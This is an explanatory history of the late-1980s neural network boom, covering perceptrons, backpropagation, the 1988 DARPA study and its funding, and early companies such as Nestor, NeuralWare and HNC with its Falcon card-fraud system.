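# The neural network boom and bust of the early 1990s, and whether deep learning is repeating it

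## What was the neural network boom, and what does "bust" mean here?

A neural network is a program or circuit made of simple connected units. The strengths of its connections, called weights, are learned from examples instead of being set by hand-written rules. Enthusiasm for neural networks has risen and fallen several times since the 1940s. One of the steepest rises began around 1986 and lasted into the early 1990s, bringing research money, publicity and dozens of new companies. By about 2000, most machine learning researchers had moved on to other methods. Neural networks returned in the 2010s as deep learning, with many more layers, far more data and fast parallel chips. People have asked ever since whether this boom will end as the earlier one did.

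### How a network computes

The basic unit of a neural network dates from 1943, when the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of a nerve cell, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). The unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the unit "fires" and outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0.

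Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both have a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Changing only the threshold, to 0.5, makes it compute "or". Training is the search for weights and thresholds that make the unit do what its builder wants.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was the best-known early machine of this kind. It had three layers of units, but only the weights leading into the last layer could change. The training rule compared the machine's output for an example with the right answer, then changed each of these weights in proportion to the error and to the signal coming through that connection. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

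Some very simple jobs have no such setting. "Exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. Suppose a single unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t could compute it. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is at least zero. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w1 and w2 are each greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

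Adding two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. They form a hidden layer, so named because its units are neither inputs nor outputs of the network. The first unit, h1, fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and the second, h2, fires if the same sum exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
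| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In effect, the hidden units count the active inputs. h1 turns on when at least one input is on, and h2 turns on when both are. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained networks with longer inputs to detect whether the number of active inputs was odd. The hidden units again learned to count, and their connections to the output alternated between positive and negative. They explain that a network without hidden units gives similar answers to similar inputs, but exclusive or requires the same answer for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which differ in both inputs. A hidden layer recodes the inputs so that those needing the same answer become similar.

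### The critique of 1969

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved such limits mathematically in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied machines like Rosenblatt's, in which each middle unit takes input from only a small part of an image. They proved that such a machine cannot tell whether the number of dark points is odd unless at least one middle unit takes input from the whole image. They also proved that telling whether a figure is in one piece requires units with more and more connections as the image grows. An ordinary computer can do both with a short program. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people cannot do either at a glance, and that the perceptron in the book was simpler than the ones its enthusiasts had in mind.

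Minsky and Papert knew that a network with hidden units could compute exclusive or, but nobody had a dependable way to train those units. The perceptron rule requires a right answer for each unit it adjusts, and the training examples supply right answers only for the output.

The Nobel Committee attributes a gap in funding to the book. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the fullest history of the episode, dates the trouble earlier. In 1961 a review article used exclusive or to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks, and in 1962 Rosenblatt published his own list of unsolved problems, which included how to train the earlier layers. By the mid-1960s the two other main American groups were struggling and moving to other work. An official of the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for much of Rosenblatt's work, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed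 to attract larger sums well before the book came out. This testimony comes from people who held or sought the money, and it suggests that the book came at the end of a decline rather than starting it. The book was influential because people took its theorems about machines with one trainable layer as a verdict on neural networks in general, and for the next fifteen years most AI money went to symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules.

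### Backpropagation and the boom

Two developments in the 1980s revived interest in neural networks. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. He defined the "energy" of each state of the network as E = −Σ wij si sj, where the sum runs over all pairs of units, si is the state of unit i and wij is the weight between i and j. Each time a unit updates, the energy falls or stays the same, so the network settles at a local minimum, a state whose energy no single unit's update can lower. If the weights are chosen so that these minima are stored patterns, the network works as a memory. When started from a misspelled word, for example, it should settle on the nearest correct one. Physicists already used nearly the same equations for magnets, and the Nobel Committee for Physics notes that the model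 gained ground once they could calculate how much such a network would hold.

Backpropagation, the other development, dealt with the problem that had stopped Rosenblatt. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a unit whose weighted sum is s outputs 1/(1 + e^−s). A small change in any weight then changes the error slightly, and calculus gives the size of that change.

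Training then runs in two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. In the backward pass, each output unit, with output o and target t, gets an error signal (t − o) × o(1 − o). The examples include no targets for hidden units, so the method computes a hidden unit's error signal from the signals of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those signals by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o). Finally, each weight changes by the product of a small constant, the error signal of the unit it leads to, and the output of the unit it comes from. The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, however many layers the network has.

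The method isn't guaranteed to find the best setting. It only moves downhill, so it can stop in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although better settings exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely happened. They trained networks hundreds of times on exclusive or and got stuck twice; one typical run took 558 sweeps through the four cases. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert pointed out that the odd-or-even task with four inputs had taken 45,200 presentations, and asked whether this was a good result or a bad one. They expected downhill methods to do worse on larger problems, but these demonstrations were too small to show whether they were right.

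Others had found versions of backpropagation before, and the 1985 report credits two of them. A short article in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), brought the method to scientists at large. It stressed that hidden units come to represent important features of a task without anyone specifying them. This was the main attraction for a field that had spent two decades putting knowledge into machines by hand.

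The number of people working on neural networks grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to a publication count by two MIT management researchers that Olazaran cites. The first large conferences met in 1987, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a study of the subject that autumn. The fall from favour was slower and is harder to date. Networks still looked new and promising to many computer scientists in the mid-1990s, but they stayed at the margin of the field until 2012, when a network's victory in an image-recognition contest changed minds.

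### A different collapse

Many accounts conflate the neural network boom and bust with the failure of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from a human specialist, because the term "AI winter" covers both. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The one that began in the late 1980s started with the failure of expert systems, which the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

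The showpiece was XCON, a program at the computer maker DEC that turned customers' orders into workable machine configurations. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied. Fear of Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project prompted government spending, and in 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described how the boom might end. The vehicles would fail to roll, the companies would fold, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this prospect the AI winter.

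Much of it came true. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Firms that had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain its rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few other companies could afford that, and sales of the software slumped.

Neural networks had almost no part in this. The standard AI textbooks of the period ignored them or, in one case, dismissed them in two sentences. Neural network research also drew different people. Olazaran reports a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers in which 34 per cent had come from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from the physical sciences and 18 per cent from computer science. The timing does not match either. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) puts the peak in attendance at AI conferences in 1986, just as the rush into neural networks was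 getting under way. DARPA was studying neural networks in the same months that it abandoned its vehicle.

The failure of expert systems helped neural networks. Critics had long complained about the labour of writing and maintaining an expert system's rules, and networks seemed to need none. The favourite example was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English text aloud. After training on 1,024 words, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and 78 per cent on new text from the same speaker. NETtalk took a summer's work, while DECtalk, the leading rule-based product, rested on some fifteen years of research. DECtalk also read better, and Dennis Klatt, whose research lay behind it, objected that the part comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years. But enthusiasts focused on how quickly NETtalk had learned, and took that as a sign of what networks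 could achieve.

Disappointment with expert systems cannot have started the boom, because in the same survey the largest numbers of people entered the field in 1986 and 1987, before the trouble with expert systems was plain to everyone. It probably helped prolong the boom by discrediting the main competitor to neural networks. In 1994 the professor who led Manchester University's AI group described AI as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success. He thought neural networks were the most recent of these.

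### Three things a bust can be

People who say that neural networks went bust in the 1990s may mean any of three things. The first is commercial failure, when products do not sell or do not do what buyers were told they would. The second is a loss of research standing, when researchers, reviewers and funding bodies turn to other methods. The third is a market fall, when share prices and investment collapse. These often happen together, because disappointed customers frighten investors and unfashionable subjects have trouble winning grants. Ted Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial hopes have driven AI booms, while the busts have also hit research funding and research fashions.

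A method's research standing and commercial success can also decline separately. Perceptrons lost their standing among researchers in the 1960s, when hardly any industry was based on them. Expert systems failed as a business, but the idea of encoding rules survived in corporate software as "business logic", and Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, finds no sign that universities stopped teaching AI. In the mid-1990s American banks began using neural networks to read the figures on cheques, but the method still gradually went out of fashion among researchers.

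A later boom could repeat one part of the 1990s and not the rest, so a comparison with deep learning has to consider each part separately. Investors can lose heavily on a technology that works if they paid too much or expected returns too soon. Researchers can abandon a method that still earns money when they find a better one.

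## What did researchers, governments and the press promise?

In 1985 a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara, California, drew 60 people. The next one, at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986, drew 160, and the organisers turned others away for lack of space. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had built trainable networks around 1960, was in the audience. Nobody recognised him until a speaker credited him with a result from 1963 and he raised his hand. He told Olazaran that the meeting felt like a family reunion, and that some of the papers made sense to him and some did not, but nobody was being very critical.

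The first big conference ran in San Diego from 21 to 24 June 1987. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) puts attendance at about 2,000, while Olazaran gives 1,500 and adds that 25 companies showed products. In November, about 750 people came to Denver for a more academic event, the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech, who chaired its programme, recalls in Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)* that he tried to reject an organiser's paper, but the general chairman overruled him.

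Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that by 1988 graduate courses at Caltech and elsewhere were turning students away. Pennisi wrote that students were drawn by the hope of a computer that could recognise objects by sight, understand and answer speech, and learn by example. They also hoped its workings might help explain the brain.

### A recording of NETtalk

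NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, seemed to bear this hope out. In a February 1989 article, reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, the science writer Naomi Freundlich described hearing Terrence Sejnowski present it at Columbia University. Sejnowski switched on a tape player, and a childlike voice repeatedly babbled a string of sounds until it became ten distinct words. He told the audience that the computer had "taught itself to pronounce English text overnight", and they applauded.

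NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. The "c" in "a cat", for example, should come out as "k". The network's weights started at random, so it babbled at first. It soon learned to separate consonants from vowels, and then learned finer distinctions. A separate speech synthesiser turned its output into speech, and the words on the tape came from a first-grader's conversation.

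It was fair to say that NETtalk learned "overnight", since one of the main experiments took about 12 hours of computer time, but not that it "taught itself", because someone had supplied the correct sound for every letter of the training text. Much of its resemblance to a child came from the synthesiser and the choice of text. NETtalk had made progress on the difficult problem of turning English spelling into sounds, but it had learned nothing about what the words meant. People who thought they had heard a child learning to talk could easily expect far more of the next machine than the results supported.

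### Loan officers, bond traders and tanks

Freundlich's article then predicted that neural networks would give the armed forces systems that recognise targets, tanks that steer themselves and missiles that chase their targets. Businesses would get "computer loan officers and bond traders" and machines that recognise handwriting and faces, and factories would get automatic inspection and better robots. She gave no dates for these predictions. An undated trade report carried by Tech Monitor called it a "certainty" that within a decade or two a robot controlled by a neural network would drive a truck or train more safely than any human.

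The military forecasts that journalists reported came from researchers. Alfred Gschwendtner of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described one in *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain*, published by The Christian Science Monitor in November 1988. He suggested that a network might serve as an apprentice to a radar operator, watching the operator's decisions until it could offer advice. Networks might also guide missiles to their targets. The newspaper said he was describing what might happen "in the future". The radar operator's skill was a sensible choice of task, because programmers had struggled to imitate it when nobody could say exactly what operators did.

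Sellers made claims about products that already existed. Adaptive Decision Systems, a small Massachusetts firm, trained a network on 5,000 credit applications, each labeled to show whether the borrower had defaulted. Its president, Murray Smith, told The Christian Science Monitor that the network made mistakes "much less often than people do, who rely on judgment". Nestor, a Rhode Island company, called its mortgage network much more consistent than human underwriters, according to *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times in September 1988. Neither article gives an error rate, and a consistent network isn't necessarily accurate.

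Thomas Knight, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a more practical objection to automated lending. If the government stopped allowing homeowners to deduct mortgage interest from their taxes, the programmer of an expert system could find the rule that calculates how much money a borrower has available and change it. A neural network has no single rule to change, because the calculation is spread over all its weights. The lender would have to wait for new examples of borrowers repaying or defaulting under the new law, then retrain the network.

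Some of the boldest statements came from scientists who were also selling the technology. Leon Cooper, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on superconductivity and had founded the company Nestor, told Reuters that he saw the technology "as being as important to the future as the telephone or the transistor". Widrow was more cautious in the same story. He said it might take a thousand years to build a whole brain, and promised only "some useful applications" in the next decade. The story still ran under a headline saying that the day of brain-like computers was dawning.

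### Seventy-seven applications, four in use

DARPA had to decide how much of this to believe. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, an official in its Tactical Technology Office, asked a group of advisers to plan a programme on neural networks. A call for ideas brought in almost 300 papers. Lupo then commissioned a $700,000 national study, which Widrow directed and Lincoln Laboratory organised. He also had foreign rivals in mind, because Europe and Japan were promoting national programmes, and he wrote that the United States had no national view of the subject.

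The study ran from 8 October 1987 to 26 February 1988. Five panels examined the state of the field, its theory, the machines available for simulating networks, applications, and future hardware. A sixth drew up a plan for DARPA. Panel members flew around the country, met almost daily and heard about 250 presentations. Marvin Minsky, the field's best-known critic, gave one titled "Progress in Neural Networks?"

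The physicist Richard Feynman, who died before the study ended, gave the panels three questions that they repeated throughout their work:

1. What are neural networks useful for?
2. What is the evidence for this?
3. Which other methods could do the same job, and how good are they?

The third question is the hardest for enthusiasts. A network that recognises 90 per cent of its targets is less impressive if a standard statistical method recognises 92 per cent with a fraction of the effort. The study could not settle such questions in five months. It relied mostly on developers' accounts, and the developers themselves wrote the detailed descriptions of the leading applications. Some panel members also had a stake in the answers. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, whose company HNC sold hardware for simulating networks, sat on the panel that assessed such hardware, and a member from Nestor sat on the applications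 panel.

Even this sympathetic group found very little in regular use. Researchers described 77 applications to it, of which MIT Lincoln Laboratory counted four as fielded systems:

- Nestor's program for judging loan applications, which the study rated as good as the best human loan officer at spotting bad risks.
- A network that watched sensors on a production line for fluorescent bulbs at GTE, the telephone and electronics company, and stopped the line if something went wrong. GTE was still installing it.
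- A speech recogniser from Intel with a vocabulary of 100 words.
- The adaptive channel equaliser, which steadied voice signals in almost all long-distance telephone systems.

The equaliser consisted of a single neuron and was "perhaps the most commercially successful" neural network so far. Neither it nor the network at GTE had a hidden layer, so neither needed backpropagation. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had trained single units of this kind in 1959. The best commercial evidence for the boom therefore came from a technique that did not depend on the discoveries that had started it.

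The other applications were simulations and demonstrations, some of them impressive. A robot forklift at the aerospace company Martin Marietta learned to pick up pallets lying at odd angles on a conveyor after an operator had guided it through as few as seven examples. A network for classifying vowels matched the error rate of the best conventional method. Nestor had a program that recognised about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters with better than 92 per cent accuracy. The study noted that 2,500 compares well with the number of characters an ordinary Japanese reader knows. However, such a reader makes fewer mistakes than the program, which at that accuracy could leave up to 32 errors on a page of 400 characters.

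The panels expected neural networks to find a niche alongside existing methods and thought it highly unlikely that the networks would replace those methods. They also declined to endorse the most popular argument of the time, that training a network would save the labour of writing a program. Nobody knew how long training would take on large, real problems, and designing a suitable network might take as much work as designing a conventional program. Lupo was more optimistic, and his foreword gave his personal view that neural networks would provide "the next major advance in computing technology".

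In his introduction, Widrow complained that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field and made it hard for an agency such as DARPA to get involved. He blamed the subject matter, since people who talk about modelling the brain, or about building computers from brain-like parts, will sound sensational even when their work is careful. As a remedy, he said the field had to show that networks could solve certain important problems "in a unique and superior way", which was close to Feynman's third question.

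### As fast as a fly

The most quoted part of the study compared machines with animals. The panels measured a network's size by its number of connections, and its speed in interconnects per second, which is the number of weighted connections a machine can compute each second. Each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. The same measure applies to a brain if we assume that each connection does one such operation whenever a signal passes. The study estimated that the human cortex has 100 billion nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. At roughly 100 signals a second, this makes 10^16 interconnects per second.

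| System | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 25,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 |
| Connection Machine CM-2, a parallel computer | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 120 million |
| Fly | 1 billion |
| Chips forecast for 1993–94 | up to 1 trillion (10^12) |
| Human cortex | 10,000 trillion (10^16) |

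The study put typical simulators of the day at 10^7 interconnects per second, a hundredth of the speed of a fly's nervous system. It forecast that experimental chips would reach about 10^12 within five or six years, a hundred-thousand-fold increase that would require speeds to double roughly every four months. It expected the gains to come from analogue chips, from gallium arsenide in place of silicon and eventually from optical devices, most of which existed only in laboratories.

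Newspapers and magazines used the chart to promise neural networks comparable to insects. Popular Science wrote that a cockroach looked like a genius next to the networks of the day, but that within five years networks might approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, which would be enough to detect stealth aircraft and survey battlefields. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, encouraged the comparison. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," he said, because they can evade, choose routes and choose targets.

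A machine that matches a bee's speed can't necessarily do what a bee does, because the measure counts multiplications, and a network with random weights performs as many of them as a trained one. To reproduce the bee's behaviour, someone would have to find the right weights for millions of connections, and the study acknowledged that the mathematics of training covered only networks of modest size. Fields told a reporter in 1988 that DARPA believed large networks would perform well on large problems, even though small ones had achieved little on small problems. He added that "the theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement", and called the programme a gamble.

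The study's advice on hardware also seemed contradictory. It warned that a shortage of computing power was holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Yet it also concluded that research would face no major hardware bottleneck for at least the next five years, provided somebody paid for "a balanced technology development program". The two statements are consistent only because of this condition, since the warning described what would happen without DARPA's money.

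A third finding is harder to reconcile with the study's argument for new hardware. When the panels plotted the existing applications on their chart, all of them fell in a small corner, well within what existing simulators could handle, so lack of speed had not kept them from reaching customers. The study attributed this to researchers without funding, who had chosen problems small enough for the personal computers they could afford. That is plausible, particularly in vision and speech. But the study gave no example of a faster machine turning a demonstration into a product, and its argument depended on that step.

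### From $390 million to $33 million

Lupo presented the resulting proposal in July 1988, at the second San Diego conference, which drew 2,200 people. The proposal asked for $390 million over eight years. Widrow, despite his complaints about hype, had wanted to ask for five times as much. The trade paper *EE Times* reported Lupo as saying he believed the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". According to Swarthmore College's *Military Funding*, the proposal named seven military uses, all complex systems for interpreting sonar, radar or infrared signals.

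Most news reports rounded the figure to $400 million, and some did not make clear that it was a recommendation, not a budget. The Reuters story described the study as bringing the field its "largest infusion of research and development funds", although DARPA had not yet approved any of the money. On 8 November the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that DARPA would spend $33 million, about a twelfth of the proposal, over the next 17 months and then consider whether to spend more. Popular Science's February 1989 article still mentioned only the $400 million, perhaps because the magazine had gone to press too early to change it.

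Accounts disagree on how long the $33 million was meant to last. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* had expected a two-year "seed grant" programme. Newspapers in November 1988 gave 17 months. Olazaran, relying on a 1989 account by Barbara Yoon of DARPA, gives 28 months. These accounts probably describe the same programme at different dates. DARPA expected work on the projects to begin only by July 1989, when eight of the original 17 months would already have passed, so a longer schedule by then would be expected. If so, 28 months is the best figure for the programme DARPA carried out, "two years" is a rounded version of it, and the approved rate of spending was about $14 million a year, compared with $49 million a year in the proposal.

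Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that successes in the first phase led to a full DARPA programme, which brought the total to eight years. Joshua Alspector had been a member of the study's hardware panel, so this is partly an insider's recollection. Eight years was the length originally proposed, but the paper gives no total cost and no indication that the funding also matched the proposal. One purpose of the first phase was to compare neural networks with the methods they were supposed to replace, as Feynman had asked.

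By 1989 the National Science Foundation, the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, NASA and the National Institutes of Health had programmes on neural networks. The European Community started one called BRAIN in 1988 or 1989, followed by two projects, Annie and Pygmalion, within its general programme for information technology. Several European governments had their own programmes, and West Germany's, begun in 1988, was the largest. In Japan, large companies and government laboratories were working on neural networks, and observers expected them to be part of the national project that would follow the Fifth Generation when it ended in 1991. Each country could cite the others' work as a reason to spend. Lupo had cited Europe and Japan, while American reporters noted that Japan was behind and meant to catch up.

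### Warnings and sales forecasts

Some people in the field said before the bust that the claims were inflated. The DARPA study reproduced a 1987 press cutting headed "Researcher Raps 'Hype' Surrounding Neural Nets". Abu-Mostafa, the programme chairman of the first NIPS conference, told Heppenheimer in *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View* that there was "a lot of hype in the field". He said the scientific problem behind it was getting a network to apply what it had learned to cases unlike its training examples. Jim Bochnowski, a venture capitalist whose firm was backing the chip company Synaptics, admitted in the same article that "we might be too early".

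The trade press printed such cautions next to the promises. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Neural networks generate interest and innovation in artificial intelligence* describes a February 1988 article in the magazine *Computerworld*, "Neural networks: Glamour and glitches". In it, an industry leader predicted that neural networks would become the standard tool for analysing large databases. Researchers warned that a network might base its decisions on "bogus variables", meaning accidental patterns in the training data, and could not show how it had reached them. These warnings are better evidence than the objections of the technology's old opponents, because they came mainly from people who worked on it and wanted it to succeed.

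Tom Schwartz, a consultant on neural networks, reported that users had fewer than 12 copies of software for building networks in June 1987 and almost 10,000 in July 1988. He forecast that sales of such tools would grow by 50 per cent a year for five years and reach $150 million by 1992, which implies a starting point of about $20 million. But Gerald Michalski, an analyst at the research firm NewScience Associates, told Reuters, "It's not an industry yet, it's a technology." The number of copies was a poor guide to future sales. As the DARPA study observed, the new companies were mostly selling products that let customers teach themselves about neural networks and experiment with them. A customer buys such a product once, out of curiosity, and buys again only if the experiment leads to something useful.

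A few years later the forecasts were much larger. Tech Monitor reported one from Market Intelligence Research, a Californian firm that presented neural networks and fuzzy logic as the successors to the disappointing expert systems of the 1980s. (Fuzzy logic is a way of reasoning with statements that can be partly true, such as "the water is warm".) The firm put the combined market at just over $300 million in 1991 and predicted almost $10 billion by 1998, which required growth of nearly 65 per cent a year. Even fast growth of 20 per cent a year would have produced a market of only about $1.1 billion. No neural network industry close to the predicted size existed in 1998.

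## Which companies sold neural networks, and what became of them?

One count made at the time found more than 100 companies working on neural networks by early 1989. In October 1988, Johnson reported in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* that "dozens of small startup companies" were springing up. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes established companies with neural network projects, such as Intel and GTE. The McGovern Foundation, looking back at the same year, writes of "hundreds of new companies", which is probably too high because many of the AI start-ups of the 1980s sold expert systems.

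Six of the companies left enough of a trail to follow.

| Company | Founded | Main product | Revenue or other sign of size | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestor | 1975 | Software for reading characters, judging loans and detecting fraud | $2.46 million, year to June 1991 | Fell behind HNC in card fraud; later sold red-light cameras |
| HNC | 1986 | Simulation hardware, then card-fraud software | 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers as customers | Sold in 2002 for $706–810 million in shares |
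| NeuralWare | About 1987 | Development software | $1–3 million in 1988 | A trade magazine's "sales leader" in 1988 |
| Neuromedical Systems | 1988 | PAPNET, a check on cervical smears | $1.67 million, first half of 1996 | Bankrupt in March 1999 |
| Neuristique | 1988 | Simulation software | A dozen founders | Closed, solvent, in 2003 |
| NetMed | 1989 | Licence to market PAPNET in parts of the US | $0.89 million in 1997 | Shares down from $9.63 in early 1997 to $0.13 in March 1999 |

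Six companies are too few to estimate a failure rate for a hundred, and these six are not typical. Four of them were publicly traded, so they published their results. A firm funded by its founders' savings might have left only a notice in a trade magazine, or no record at all. The missing firms probably did worse on average, since companies with growing sales have good reason to publicize them.

Even so, a small firm that dropped out of sight did not necessarily fail. A dozen friends founded the French company Neuristique, whose mission statement included neural networks, artificial brains and space exploration. It lasted 15 years. On the web page *Neuristique s.a*, one of the founders recalls that the company was "in the black" when it closed, that it closed because its structure had become too heavy for its activities, and that some of the friendships did not survive.

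### Tools for the curious

The new companies mostly sold development kits, which were programs, and sometimes circuit boards, for building and training networks. The mathematician Casey Klimasauskas and his wife Jane started NeuralWare in Sewickley, Pennsylvania, with $90,000. According to The Scientist's *Entrepreneur Briefs*, the company sold between $1 million and $3 million of software in 1988 and expected to make a profit 21 months after its founding. The magazine *Synapse Connection* called NeuralWare "the sales leader in neural computing products".

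These results were good for a family firm but small for the leader of a celebrated industry. Tom Schwartz's forecast of $150 million by 1992 implies that customers spent roughly $30 million on development tools in 1988, and NeuralWare had at most a tenth of that. Either many rivals shared the rest, some selling much more expensive hardware, or the market was smaller than Schwartz thought.

Customers bought kits because they had read about what neural networks could do. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Low-IQ Computing* (1989) listed airlines that were starting to allocate seats with networks, banks that reported fewer defaults after using them on loan applications, and electronic eyes that looked for faulty parts on assembly lines. To build an application like these, a customer could use a kit only for the training. Before that, the customer had to collect and label examples, decide how to turn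 them into numbers, and choose the size of the network. Afterward, the customer had to compare the network's results with those of the existing method and connect it to the company's other computers.

This limited what a toolkit company could earn, because it charged the same price to a customer who saved millions as to one who gave up after a week. A company could instead do all the steps for one kind of customer with one expensive problem, and charge according to what the solution was worth. That required more money at the start and some knowledge of the customer's business, and it could fail completely if the company picked the wrong problem.

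Financial forecasting seemed an obvious use for neural networks. By October 1988, Johnson reported, people could already buy neural network programs to predict the movement of the Standard & Poor's share index. HNC ran a test with American Express and said it had successfully extracted features from foreign exchange data, according to WatersTechnology's *Hecht-Neilsen, American Express Test Neural Model For Forex Trades*. Finding features in price data is not the same as making money from them, however, and the article remarked that "It's proprietary and we can't discuss it" was an all too familiar refrain.

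The secrecy makes these firms almost impossible to judge. Someone with a program that predicts prices well can earn more by trading on it privately than by selling copies. If many people buy copies, they all act on the same signal, and the price moves before most of them can profit. The programs on sale were therefore unlikely to be the best ones, and any firm that did well had a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

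In the early 1990s, Japanese manufacturers sold washing machines and other household appliances under the label "neuro-fuzzy". Fuzzy rules set the length of a wash, for example, from how full the machine was and how dirty the water looked. Engineers used a neural network to tune those rules from examples, generally before the machine left the factory. Buyers paid for the whole machine, so nobody can say how much of the price was due to the network. This is partly why forecasts such as the $10 billion one for neural networks and fuzzy logic together are hard to check.

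### HNC and the stolen card

HNC began as a toolkit seller. Robert Hecht-Nielsen founded it in San Diego in 1986, according to KMJ's *AI Pioneer Was Ahead of the Curve, Bridged Differences*, and its early products included hardware for simulating networks. It found a better business in September 1992, when it introduced Falcon, a system for detecting payment card fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud* reported that HNC had helped develop the underlying technology for the Defense Department, and that smart weapons used similar methods to find their targets. It put annual losses from card theft and counterfeiting at about $1.5 billion.

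When a customer presents a card, the shop asks the bank that issued it to authorise the purchase. Falcon ran on the bank's premises and estimated the probability that each purchase was fraudulent. It compared the purchase with the cardholder's habits and with the latest trends in fraud, according to an HNC press release of August 1993 preserved on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993).

A system of this kind compares each purchase with the cardholder's habits, because the same purchase can be normal for one person and alarming for another. Suppose a card is usually used for groceries and petrol near its owner's home, for around $40 each time. Someone then uses it to buy a $900 television in another state, an hour after two similar purchases. The system keeps a profile of each card, which it uses to calculate the network's inputs. These are numbers representing how large the purchase is compared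 with the usual amount, how long it has been since the last purchase, and how often the card is used in this sort of shop. The hidden units combine the inputs, since an unusual amount may matter much more when the place is also unusual. The network then produces a score, which is higher the more the purchase resembles past frauds.

The issuer then decides how high a score must be to raise an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million daily purchases are fraudulent. A program that called every purchase genuine would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would catch no fraud, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. If the issuer sets the threshold so that the network flags 60 per cent of the frauds and 0.5 per cent of the genuine purchases, it raises about 5,600 alerts a day, of which only 600 are real. But if checking each alert costs $5 and stopping a fraud saves $300, the issuer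 spends $28,000 a day to save $180,000.

A network with many faults could therefore still pay for itself, because a person dealt with its mistakes before they did much harm. FICO, which now owns Falcon, writes in *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* that the scores are meant to help analysts act on the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. It also describes a component called the Reason Reporter, which attaches reasons to each score. A fraud analyst needs only a hint about where to look, not a full account of how the network reached its decision, which critics in the 1980s had complained that networks could not give.

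Card fraud also supplied a large number of examples with known answers, which most applications lacked. Cardholders label the data for free when they read their statements and report purchases they did not make. The *R & D Status Report* (1991), from a project on how hardware precision affects neural networks, describes a set of more than 300,000 samples, very few of them fraudulent. The set was about ten times as large as the project's character-recognition set. Adaptive Decision Systems, by comparison, had trained its credit network on 5,000 loan applications. The project's researchers planned to divide such data into perhaps ten parts, train on some and test on the others, and then rotate them.

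The companies that paid for Falcon also bore the losses from fraud, so they could compare those losses before and after installing it without relying on HNC's claims.

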